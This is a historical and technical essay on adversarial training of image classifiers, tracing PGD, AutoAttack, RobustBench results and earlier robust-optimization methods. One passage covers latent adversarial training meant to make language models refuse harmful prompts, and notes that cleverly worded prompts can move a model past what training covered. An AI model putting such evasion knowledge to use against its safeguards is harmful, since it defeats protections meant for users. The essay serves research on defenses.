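Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to break the networks. According to MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), they first kept one network's weights secret, then released them in October 2017 for attackers who wanted full access. They accepted entries until May 2022. On a copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms, the best attack is from August 2021. After four years of attempts, it had lowered the network's accuracy from the original 89.3% to 88.00%.

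Croce and Hein (2020) ran the most systematic test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a new loss. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

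The new loss addresses another way PGD can fail. Suppose a network scores the correct label 40 points above the only other label. The probability of the correct label is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. Dividing both scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the probability to about 98% and restores the gradient. The new loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the version of PGD with the usual loss and 40.22% under the full ensemble.

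Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell to zero for some networks, including an MNIST network with a reported figure of 64.25%.

The 2017 networks from Mądry and colleagues kept most of their reported robustness under AutoAttack. Their accuracy was 44.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% in the original paper, and 88.50% on MNIST, compared with 89.3% under PGD with 20 restarts. Several newer defenses with higher reported scores turned out to be less robust than these networks, and the best ones were all variations on adversarial training. On MNIST, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, so an attack without gradients was slightly stronger than PGD, the supposedly universal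 first-order adversary, even within the allowed perturbations.

The claim to novelty has two parts, one about method and one about measurement. The method was to run a multi-step attack with a random start inside the training loop and to use a large enough network. The claim about method is well supported, because earlier attempts with deep networks had not produced lasting robustness and this one did.

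The measurement claim was that PGD comes close enough to the true worst case that a network's accuracy under PGD can serve as its robust accuracy. Judging by later attacks, this was nearly right for these two networks within their perturbation limits. It was wrong as a general rule, and researchers who relied on PGD to evaluate other defenses often badly overestimated how robust those defenses were.

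Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and a lower limit requires a proof. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST network from certified training whose robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. No similar proof accompanied the networks of 2017, so nobody knows how far their true robust accuracy lies below the accuracy measured under attack.

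### More data and more computation

The method has since improved a great deal, mainly through more training data and larger networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has made AutoAttack the standard test. The table lists some of the steps on CIFAR-10, all for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. Carmon and colleagues used additional training data in 2019, and by 2023 the leading model, from Peng and colleagues, was trained on images made by a generative model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 500 million training samples, compared with the 50,000 training images originally in CIFAR-10.

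| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest figure, using the network of Bartoldson and colleagues without retraining it. For each internal channel, the method computes the average value over the training set and replaces every value close to that average with the average itself. Small variations around the average carry little information about the correct label, but an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also makes the gradient zero near the average. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack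 to guard against gradient masking, but a gain of 1.57 percentage points from this kind of step is less convincing than a gain from training.

The record still stood in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard. The newest of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for this kind of attack dated from 2024.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), came within a third of a percentage point of it using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their larger transformer's robust accuracy was 72.17% after 2,000 passes' worth of training and 74.97% after 10,000. Adding data made a bigger difference. Their smaller transformer had an accuracy of 56.85% under 40-step PGD when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of the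 training data. The gain fits the earlier sign that the wide network of 2017 had mainly failed to generalize.

Progress has been similar on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of larger photographs. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network from the previous year against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255, and measured a robust accuracy of 27.6%. The best network that Amini and colleagues started from had 59.56%, and their modification raised it to 62.12%.

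Newer work has also weakened the 2017 conclusion that training needs a multi-step attack. Multi-step training dependably avoids the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM, and plain FGSM training is still prone to it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio (2025)*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at a limit of 12/255 had 80.23% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. But *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See (2026)* suggests that one-step training can avoid the collapse too. It adds a safeguard to a one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and an 18-layer network kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. This is better than the seven-step result of 2017, although a multi-step method that uses several times as much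 computation still does better.

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale alone could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results to a formula that researchers also use for language models. For training images of perfect quality it reads

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

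where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants to fit. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is roughly a billion times the computation used in their largest training runs, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. It is still good evidence that scaling up the 2017 method will not be enough in practice.

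The ceiling may be due more to the box than to the networks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The team counted 727 of these images as invalid because too few of the labelers recognized the original label. Some of the images no longer showed any clear object, and others clearly showed the wrong one, such as a horse that now looked like something else. If people would correctly label every image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

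Three labelers from the same team are a small sample, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. But the result casts doubt on the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8 out of 255 per pixel never alters the correct label. A score of 100% would be the wrong goal if such changes sometimes do alter it.

### Perturbations inside language models

Robustness takes a lot of computation even on CIFAR-10's tiny images. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ operations to train their best network. By their rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, an early open language model, took about $4\times10^{22}$. They note that the amount of computation required has led researchers to question whether adversarial training is practical for large language models.

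Text poses a further problem because it has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. An attacker has to replace whole words or parts of words, and gradient steps do not apply directly to such choices. But a language model turns its input into vectors before processing it, and those can change by small amounts. Researchers therefore add the perturbation to the vectors, either at the input or in a later layer, where the method is called latent adversarial training. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the vectors that the model computes from a prompt $x$, the problem becomes

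$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, h_\theta(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the response that the model should give, such as a refusal when the prompt asks for help with a crime. PGD can search for $\delta$ much as it does for images. Training usually includes ordinary text as well, since a model that refused everything would also have a low worst-case loss on harmful prompts.

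The loop is the same as in 2017, but the perturbation set no longer describes what an attacker can do. Many vectors in the ball do not correspond to any text someone could type, and a cleverly worded prompt can move the vectors by much more than $\varepsilon$. Even solving the inner maximization exactly would therefore not establish how the model responds to a new prompt.

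## What the authors of 2013 to 2017 drew on

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the first adversarial training of a deep network in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The training perturbed hidden layers, as latent adversarial training of language models does now. They presented it as a preliminary experiment and compared it to a technique from computer vision, without mentioning robust optimization. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues placed the same kind of training in a tradition that went back to Wald.

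The texts and reference lists of papers from 2013 to 2017 show a good deal about who took what from whom, but a citation doesn't prove influence, because authors may have found the work after they had the idea. They may also have read work they didn't cite.

### Hard examples from computer vision

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what neural networks learn, and adversarial examples were one of two odd properties they reported. To make one, they picked a wrong label $l$ and looked for a small change $r$ that would produce it:

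$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x+r, l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^d.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the size of the change matters. They adjusted it until the network gave the wrong label, and solved each problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based algorithm. This was slow because each example required a full optimization.

They trained on the ordinary training set mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%. The same kind of network had 1.6% error with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results.

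All these figures are for unaltered images. Szegedy and colleagues gave no figures for how well the trained network resisted new attacks, so in 2013 adversarial training was mainly a way to make a network generalize better.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) cites hard-negative mining as the precedent for adversarial training. In hard-negative mining, a vision system is trained further on the examples it gets badly wrong. Adversarial training creates new hard examples instead of selecting existing ones. Nearly all of the paper's 13 references are on deep learning and computer vision, and none is on robust optimization, decision theory, or the robust classifiers of the previous decade.

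Another part of the paper looks much more like robust optimization, though Szegedy and colleagues did not make the connection. For each layer of a network, they computed an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change to its input. Multiplying these bounds gives an upper bound for the whole network. If two layers have bounds of 2 and 3, for example, a change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.6. They pointed out that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, and suggested penalizing large bounds during training. Safe approximations rely on the same reasoning. For a well-known image network of 2012, the bounds for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, which is far too large to give a useful guarantee.

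### The worst case as an interpretation

Szegedy was also a coauthor of the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, and Goodfellow was a coauthor of the 2013 one. The new attack needed only one gradient, so it was cheap enough to run at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after an attack:

$$\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big).$$

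They too looked first at the error on ordinary test images. It fell from 0.94% to 0.84% for their original MNIST network, and to an average of 0.782% for one with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. They then wrote that the network had become "somewhat resistant" to adversarial examples.

The worst case enters the discussion of deep networks only after these results. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the procedure can be seen as minimizing the worst-case error on data perturbed by an adversary, and that this can be interpreted as learning to play a game. In the same passage, they argued that training also minimizes an upper bound on the average loss under random noise. They compared it to active learning, in which an algorithm selects new points to be labeled, and to mining hard examples, a comparison similar to one in the 2013 paper. They never wrote the min-max problem for a network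 as a formula, and half of their training loss involves no adversary.

For logistic regression they went further and derived the exact worst-case loss by substituting the sign of the gradient into the loss function, which puts the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ inside that function. They compared this with $L^1$ weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. In the running example, with weights $(2,-1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attack raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.341, while weight decay with the same coefficient would add 0.6. The difference grows as the classifier becomes more confident. With weights five times as large, the worst-case loss is only about 0.011, while weight decay adds 3. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and more so in deep networks. When they applied it to the first layer of an MNIST network,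 even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the $\varepsilon$ they used for adversarial training, left the training error above 5%.

Goodfellow and colleagues seem not to have been working from optimization theory. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of the training loss does not account for how the attack will change when the parameters change. They regarded this as a limitation and tried smoother attacks that avoid it, but these improved the network less. Danskin's theorem is relevant here because it allows training to treat an exact worst-case attack as fixed when computing the gradient. FGSM is not exact for deep networks, so the theorem would not have resolved the matter, but someone who came from robust optimization would probably have mentioned it. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" has 19 references,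 none of them on robust optimization or the earlier robust classifiers.

### Two papers in one month

In November 2015, two groups independently wrote down the min-max problem for neural networks. Neither cited the other.

Ruitong Huang and three coauthors started from the 2014 paper, credited Goodfellow and his coauthors with the min-max problem, and thanked Goodfellow for discussions. They contributed a formal treatment of the problem, in which the attacker may make any change up to a given size, and derived a training algorithm from it to replace the earlier heuristics. They justified the algorithm's parameter updates by proving a rule much like Danskin's theorem.

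Huang and colleagues also extended the logistic regression result from the box to any norm, which gave them the dual-norm rule that Ben-Tal and his colleagues had published in a textbook six years earlier. Huang and colleagues cited neither Danskin nor any work on robust optimization.

They also tested perturbations of hidden layers, and their result differed from the 2013 one. On MNIST, a network trained on perturbed inputs classified 86.2% of images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 83.6% for the 2014 method. A somewhat smaller network trained on perturbed hidden-layer values classified only 64.6% correctly.

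In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) started from robust optimization, which they introduced with the 2009 book by Ben-Tal and colleagues. They gave each training example its own uncertainty set and arrived at the same problem as the 2017 one on a finite training set, differing only in notation.

Shaham and colleagues drew on robust optimization for methods as well as vocabulary. They cited two 2009 papers by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, which show that ordinary regression and support vector machines with certain penalties are solutions to worst-case problems, and used these results to explain why adversarial training might improve accuracy on ordinary images. They also described their approach as closely related to an algorithm by Mutapcic and Boyd, which solves a worst-case problem using a solver for the original one. This is the most direct transfer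 of methods from robust optimization to deep learning documented in this group of papers. The paper by Shaham and colleagues came 19 months before the one by Mądry and colleagues.

Shaham and colleagues used robust optimization to explain an existing method, training on adversarial examples, rather than to devise a new one. They say that earlier authors had used the method with good results, and that their own aim was to make the min-max interpretation of the 2014 paper rigorous.

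In November 2015, one group reached the min-max problem through robust optimization and another reached it through the deep learning literature. Their two papers are the best evidence that the formula alone does not show which field a later paper drew on.

### One step in practice

Shaham and colleagues approximated the loss linearly, which reduced the inner maximization to a single step. This step is FGSM for the $\ell_\infty$ box and follows the gradient for the $\ell_2$ ball. For the $\ell_1$ ball, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, and they found MNIST digits that a network misclassified after a change to one pixel.

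They also named projected gradient descent as a general way to carry out the inner step. As written, the remark applies to the linear approximation, where many small steps achieve no more than one well-chosen step, so it anticipates the 2017 method less than it may seem to.

Shaham and colleagues tested their method on 1,203 altered MNIST images and 1,712 altered CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network had classified each original correctly and its altered version incorrectly, so its accuracy on the altered images was zero by construction. They then retrained the network with each of the three uncertainty sets.

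| Training | MNIST, original images | MNIST, altered images | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| $\ell_1$ ball | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| $\ell_2$ ball | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| $\ell_\infty$ box | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The gains on altered images are large, but they overstate the protection because the test used the same images throughout, none of them designed to fool the retrained networks. Shaham and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using FGSM to make new examples against each network. The retrained networks again did better than the ordinary ones.

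Mądry and colleagues objected that tests with FGSM alone are unreliable. They cited a test in which a network kept an accuracy of 70% although the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The network must then give every image the same label, so with ten classes of similar size, its true robust accuracy cannot be much more than 10%. FGSM had failed to find the successful attacks. The criticism is slightly too broad, because the fixed collection also included $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, though these were also single-step.

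### Where the multi-step attack came from

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as their attack. They cited a 2016 paper on adversarial training on ImageNet, by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, for the multi-step version of FGSM, and remarked that this version was essentially PGD. They also gave as a reason for their choice that PGD is the standard method for large constrained optimization problems. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with extending FGSM to repeated steps and to attacks that aim for a chosen label.

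Madry et al. (2017) took their attack, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from deep learning and recognized it as projected gradient descent, a textbook optimization algorithm. They also took two things from Kurakin et al.'s ImageNet paper, "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale": the term "label leaking", for the way FGSM-trained networks learn to recognize the attack's pattern, and the observation that large networks benefit more from adversarial training.

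Kurakin and colleagues decided against training on multi-step attacks. According to Mądry and colleagues, Kurakin's group reported that such attacks required too much computation and brought no significant benefit. An attack with $k$ steps makes training take about $k+1$ times as long, so training with seven steps on CIFAR-10 took roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. Shaham and colleagues expected their one-step method only to double the training time.

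### Three versions of the 2017 paper

Mądry and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017, published a version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, and posted a revision in September 2019. The paper's reference list changed twice in ways that are relevant to its history.

In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues cited three works by Wald, all for the one sentence that traces the formula back to him, and used none of his results. They also cited the 2009 book on robust optimization once, as an overview of a field that researchers had studied "outside deep learning for multiple decades". They cited no robust classifier from before 2013. The closest work they cited is a 2016 doctoral thesis by MohamadAli Torkamani on large-margin methods (which include support vector machines) in adversarial settings. It appears only in long lists of recent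 work on adversarial examples.

The ICLR version adds the 2004 spam-filter paper by Dalvi and colleagues, placing it first in a list introduced with the words "recent work", although the paper was more than 13 years old. This version also contains the clearest statement about priority. Mądry and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the explicit min-max problem first appeared "in the context of adversarial examples" in three papers of 2015, namely the two from November and one by Lyu and colleagues. The phrase about context matters because Globerson and Roweis had formulated a min-max problem for classifiers in 2006, but with deleted features instead of imperceptible changes.

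The September 2019 version adds citations to Globerson and Roweis, the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, and the survey by Biggio and Roli.

| Work cited | June 2017 | ICLR 2018 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wald, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wald, *Statistical Decision Functions* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
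| Shaham and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2015 | No | Yes | No |
| Torkamani, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | No | No | Yes |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | No | No | Yes |
| Biggio and Roli | No | No | Yes |

The ICLR version cites a paper from September 2017, so Mądry and colleagues were still revising it then. They added the citation of Dalvi and colleagues between June 2017 and the conference in 2018. They probably added the other three later, between the conference version and September 2019. Biggio and Roli had meanwhile published a survey in which they complained about forgotten work, and Mądry and colleagues cite it, so the complaint may well have prompted the additions.

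Mądry and colleagues conceded less than Biggio and Roli had asked for. They now say that the study of adversarial machine learning began before deep networks were widely used, and they cite the papers of 2004 and 2006 as examples. They cite the 2013 attack alongside the paper by Szegedy and colleagues as evidence that efficient attacks exist, but they do not cite it for projected gradient descent. They do not mention that Globerson and Roweis had already trained a classifier on a min-max objective, and they credit the 2014 paper with introducing adversarial training.

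The 2019 revision leaves out the paper by Lyu and colleagues, which only the ICLR version cites. This suggests that Mądry and colleagues started the revision from the earlier text instead of the conference paper.

### Influence and resemblance

The influence of each deep learning paper on the next is well documented. Each group cited its predecessors and said what it wanted to improve, and some people contributed to more than one paper. Goodfellow was a coauthor in 2013, 2014 and 2016, and advised Huang and colleagues in 2015. Mądry and colleagues got the training loop, the box of allowed changes and the multi-step attack through this series of papers.

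Robust optimization also had a documented influence, but only from 2015, and it mostly changed how researchers understood a method they already had. This new understanding also changed how Mądry and colleagues worked. They first decided which changes a network should withstand and then looked for an algorithm, whereas earlier authors had started from a particular attack. Once they treated attacks as solvers for the inner maximization, FGSM was a poor solver, and the obvious remedy was to use a better one. They also used Danskin's theorem to justify the parameter update. This way of thinking may have led them to persist with multi-step training after Kurakin and colleagues had given it up, although they do not say so.

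They could have taken the approach from Shaham and colleagues' paper, whose subtitle already contained the words "through robust optimization", or from their own knowledge of optimization. Their paper is consistent with either explanation.

The case that later work drew on Wald or on the classifiers of 2002 to 2012 rests on resemblance, except for the work of Xu and colleagues, which Shaham and colleagues cited directly. Mądry and colleagues knew of Wald's work by June 2017, but nothing in their paper depends on it. None of the reference lists from 2013 to June 2017 includes the min-max classifiers of Globerson and Roweis or their successors, although two of those earlier papers share an objective and a training loop with the later work. Earlier ideas could conceivably have reached Mądry and colleagues through Torkamani's thesis, but their paper acknowledges no formula or method from it.

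Dated drafts or emails from before June 2017 would show whether Mądry and colleagues began with the min-max formula or added it after multi-step training had worked, and when they added the references to Wald. The public ICLR reviews could show whether a reviewer asked for citations to the papers by Dalvi and Lyu. Intermediate versions of the text might narrow the dates further.

For the earlier papers, interviews would be more useful, because so little about their origins is in print. Goodfellow could say where the idea of an adversarial game came from. It may have come from generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other and which Goodfellow and other colleagues had introduced earlier in 2014, but the FGSM paper does not cite them. Szegedy and colleagues could say whether, when they wrote their paper, they knew of the gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues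 had published a few months earlier. But memories of who read what more than ten years ago are unreliable, so a dated draft or a reviewer's comment would be stronger evidence.

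## Whether gradient search for worst cases was already known

Biggio and Roli base their charge of rediscovery on a 2013 gradient attack on already trained classifiers. Optimization researchers had gone further by then, with algorithms that search numerically for a worst case, improve the decision against it and search again, as adversarial training does. They needed these algorithms for problems that had no robust counterpart a computer could solve.

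### A growing list of worst cases

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, dealt with problems that are easy to solve once the uncertain data $u$ are known. Their method builds up a list of possible values of $u$, called scenarios:

1. Start with a list that contains only the expected value of $u$.
2. Find the best decision that satisfies the constraints in every scenario on the list.
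3. For each constraint, ask a "pessimizing oracle" for the value of $u$ that violates it most under this decision. The oracle is any routine that solves the inner maximization, exactly or approximately.
4. Add the violating values to the list and return to step 2. Stop when no violation exceeds a set tolerance.

Suppose a firm can buy or sell up to one unit of a currency before the price changes by some $u$ between $-1$ and 1. If it sells $x$ units, with purchases counted as negative, its loss is $xu$. The firm expects a rise of 0.5, so it buys one unit. The worst case is then a fall of 1, which would cost it 1. If the firm prepares for both scenarios, the safest decision is not to trade, and no price change can then cause a loss. Preparing only for the latest scenario would lead it to sell one unit for fear of a fall, then buy one for fear of a rise, and keep alternating forever, always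 exposed to a loss of 1.

When the oracle is exact, keeping the old scenarios also makes it possible to show that a solution is optimal. The problem in step 2 has fewer constraints than the true worst-case problem, so its best value is at least as good as the true optimum. If its solution also passes the worst-case check, that solution must be optimal for the true problem.

The list also forces the method to stop. Each rejected decision violates some new scenario by more than the tolerance $V$, and every later decision satisfies that scenario. If the constraint values change by at most $G$ per unit of distance, each later decision must lie more than $V/G$ away from the rejected one. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, so the number of rounds is at most

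$$\Big(1+\frac{2RG}{V}\Big)^n.$$

Mutapcic and Boyd omit the factor of 2 because their proof treats the diameter of a small ball as its radius. With $R=G=1$ and $V=0.1$, the bound is 441 rounds for two variables and about $10^{13}$ for ten. In practice the method typically needed about ten rounds. The argument does not require the constraints to be convex in the decision, but convexity makes step 2 solvable.

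For many problems, no exact oracle is available. When $u$ can vary within a box, Mutapcic and Boyd suggested moving each coordinate to the upper end of its interval if the derivative is positive and to the lower end if it is negative. If $u$ is an image and all the intervals have the same width, this is FGSM, published more than five years before Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it for neural networks. Mutapcic and Boyd offered it as a simple approximation and a possible starting point for a local search. They also mentioned running local searches from random points, with more restarts for more effort. Since an approximate oracle underestimates the violations and can end the method too early, they advised using maximum effort for the final check, which would also have improved later tests of defenses that used only FGSM.

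One of Mutapcic and Boyd's test problems involved two masses connected by springs and dampers. The task was to choose 50 successive values of a force to bring the masses to a target state, although the masses, springs and dampers could each differ slightly from their listed values. A force that was perfect for the listed values could miss the target by as much as 0.68. After six rounds, the method found one with a worst miss of 0.15, though it missed by 0.04 when the listed values were right. To find the worst case, the oracle checked only the 64 corners of the box of possible values. Mutapcic and Boyd had no proof that the worst case was at a corner, so they ran local searches from the corners and tried random values, and found nothing worse. Mądry and colleagues later relied on the same kind of evidence when they restarted PGD from random points.

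Adversarial training differs from this method mainly in that it discards the attacked images after each gradient step instead of adding them to a list. Keeping them all would be hard, because 200 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would produce 10 million. Small steps partly make up for discarding them. If the firm changes its position by only 0.1 in response to each worst case, it moves towards zero and then stays within 0.1 of it. Mutapcic and Boyd tried keeping only the most violated scenarios, up to 250 in a problem with 50 variables, and the method still converged, though more slowly and erratically. Szegedy and colleagues maintained a pool of adversarial examples in 2013, so their procedure was closer to the older method in this respect than the 2017 loop is.

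In 2009, Mutapcic and Boyd wrote that the ideas behind their method were not new, and related it to cutting-plane algorithms, which go back to a 1960 paper by Kelley.

### Several bad neighbors at once

The spring problem is complicated in the uncertain data but convex in the decision. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2010), in *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems*, gave up convexity in the decision too. They considered engineering designs whose cost $f(x)$ comes out of a computer simulation, with no usable formula. Manufacturing errors can move the finished product away from the design $x$ by up to $\Gamma$, so the problem is

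$$\min_x\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\Gamma} f(x+\Delta).$$

Their algorithm is a local search:

1. Run gradient ascent from several starting points near the current design, and collect the "bad neighbors", the points whose cost is close to the highest found.
2. Look for a direction that leads away from all the bad neighbors at once.
3. Move the design in that direction and start again. Stop when no such direction exists.

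If the bad neighbors lie at displacements $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$, the second step amounts to solving

$$\min_{d,\,\beta}\;\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_2\le 1,\;\; d\cdot\Delta_i\le\beta\;\text{ for every } i.$$

A negative $\beta$ means that $d$ points away from every bad neighbor. Finding the best $d$ is a second-order cone program, which is easy to solve even though $f$ is not convex. For bad neighbors at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$, the best direction is $(-1,0)$, with $\beta=-0.6$. A step directly away from the first neighbor would bring the design closer to the second.

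Bertsimas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a polynomial in two variables and on a nanophotonics problem, in which the design is an arrangement of small objects that scatter electromagnetic waves. The second problem has 100 design variables and a highly nonconvex objective. Starting from a design that ordinary optimization had already tuned, the algorithm found one that performed significantly better in the worst case and almost as well when there were no errors.

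Of the older optimization methods discussed here, this one is the most similar to adversarial training. Both use repeated gradient steps to find bad points of a nonconvex function, without a guarantee of finding the worst, and then improve the decision locally. The older method is more thorough in one respect, because it accounts for several bad points, while adversarial training usually uses one per image.

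But the older method, by Bertsimas and colleagues, had a single cost function and one neighborhood to search, while a network has a separate worst case for each of tens of thousands of training images. Their method didn't use random minibatches, so every move used a fresh search of the whole problem. That problem had 100 variables, and a deep network has millions of parameters. They also had no equivalent of test images, whereas a network has to resist attacks on images it has never seen.

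The problems also differ mathematically. In the basic version studied by Bertsimas and colleagues, the errors affect the design itself, so changing the design can put a bad nearby point out of range. The corresponding errors in a network would be changes to its parameters, but adversarial training perturbs the images. Changing the parameters doesn't move the box around an image, so training has to lower the loss at the bad point. Bertsimas and colleagues did extend their method to uncertain parameters of the optimization problem, which are closer to perturbed inputs.

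### Repeated play between two learners

In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) set out to solve worst-case problems using only a solver for the ordinary problem, without the exponential number of rounds that Mutapcic and Boyd's bound allows. They used online learning, the study of how to make repeated choices when the payoff of each choice becomes known only afterwards. Its standard measure of success is regret, the difference between the learner's total payoff and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

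Their simpler algorithm treats the uncertain data as one of the players. In each round, the data for every constraint take one projected gradient step that increases the violation,

$$u^{t}=\Pi_U\big(u^{t-1}+\eta\,\nabla_u f(x^{t-1},u^{t-1})\big),$$

and the solver then finds a decision $x^t$ that satisfies the constraints for the new data up to an error of $\varepsilon$. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the average decision $\bar x$. The first formula is a PGD step without the sign function, placed inside an optimization loop three years before the paper by Mądry and colleagues.

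The proof fits on one line:

$$\max_{u\in U} f(\bar x,u)\;\le\;\max_{u\in U}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(x^t,u)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(x^t,u^t)+\frac{GD}{\sqrt T}\;\le\;2\varepsilon.$$

Here $G$ bounds the gradient with respect to the data, and $D$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set. The first inequality holds because $f$ is convex in the decision. The second is the regret bound for gradient steps, and requires $f$ to be concave in the data and the uncertainty set to be convex. The last holds for $T\ge G^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$, because the solver keeps each term of the sum below $\varepsilon$. With $G=D=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the algorithm needs 10,000 calls to the solver, regardless of the number of variables.

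In the currency example, suppose the price change starts at 0.5 and moves in steps of 0.2. The firm buys one unit in each of the first three rounds, until the price change turns negative, and then alternates between selling and buying one unit. Each decision is as risky as before, but the average over 100 rounds is a purchase of 0.02 units, which can lose at most 0.02.

Averaging parameters does not work for networks. Two networks can both compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ but have their two hidden units in opposite order, so that the first has input weights of 1 and $-1$ and the second has $-1$ and 1. Averaging their parameters gives input weights of zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input. The first inequality in the older guarantee therefore fails for deep networks, and the second fails because of the lack of concavity in the input.

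The algorithm also reverses how adversarial training divides its computation. It takes one step to worsen the data and then solves the decision problem completely, whereas Mądry and colleagues took many steps to worsen each image and then one to improve the network. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) is closer to adversarial training because it replaces the full solutions with gradient-based steps, which require less computation, but it too is limited to convex problems.

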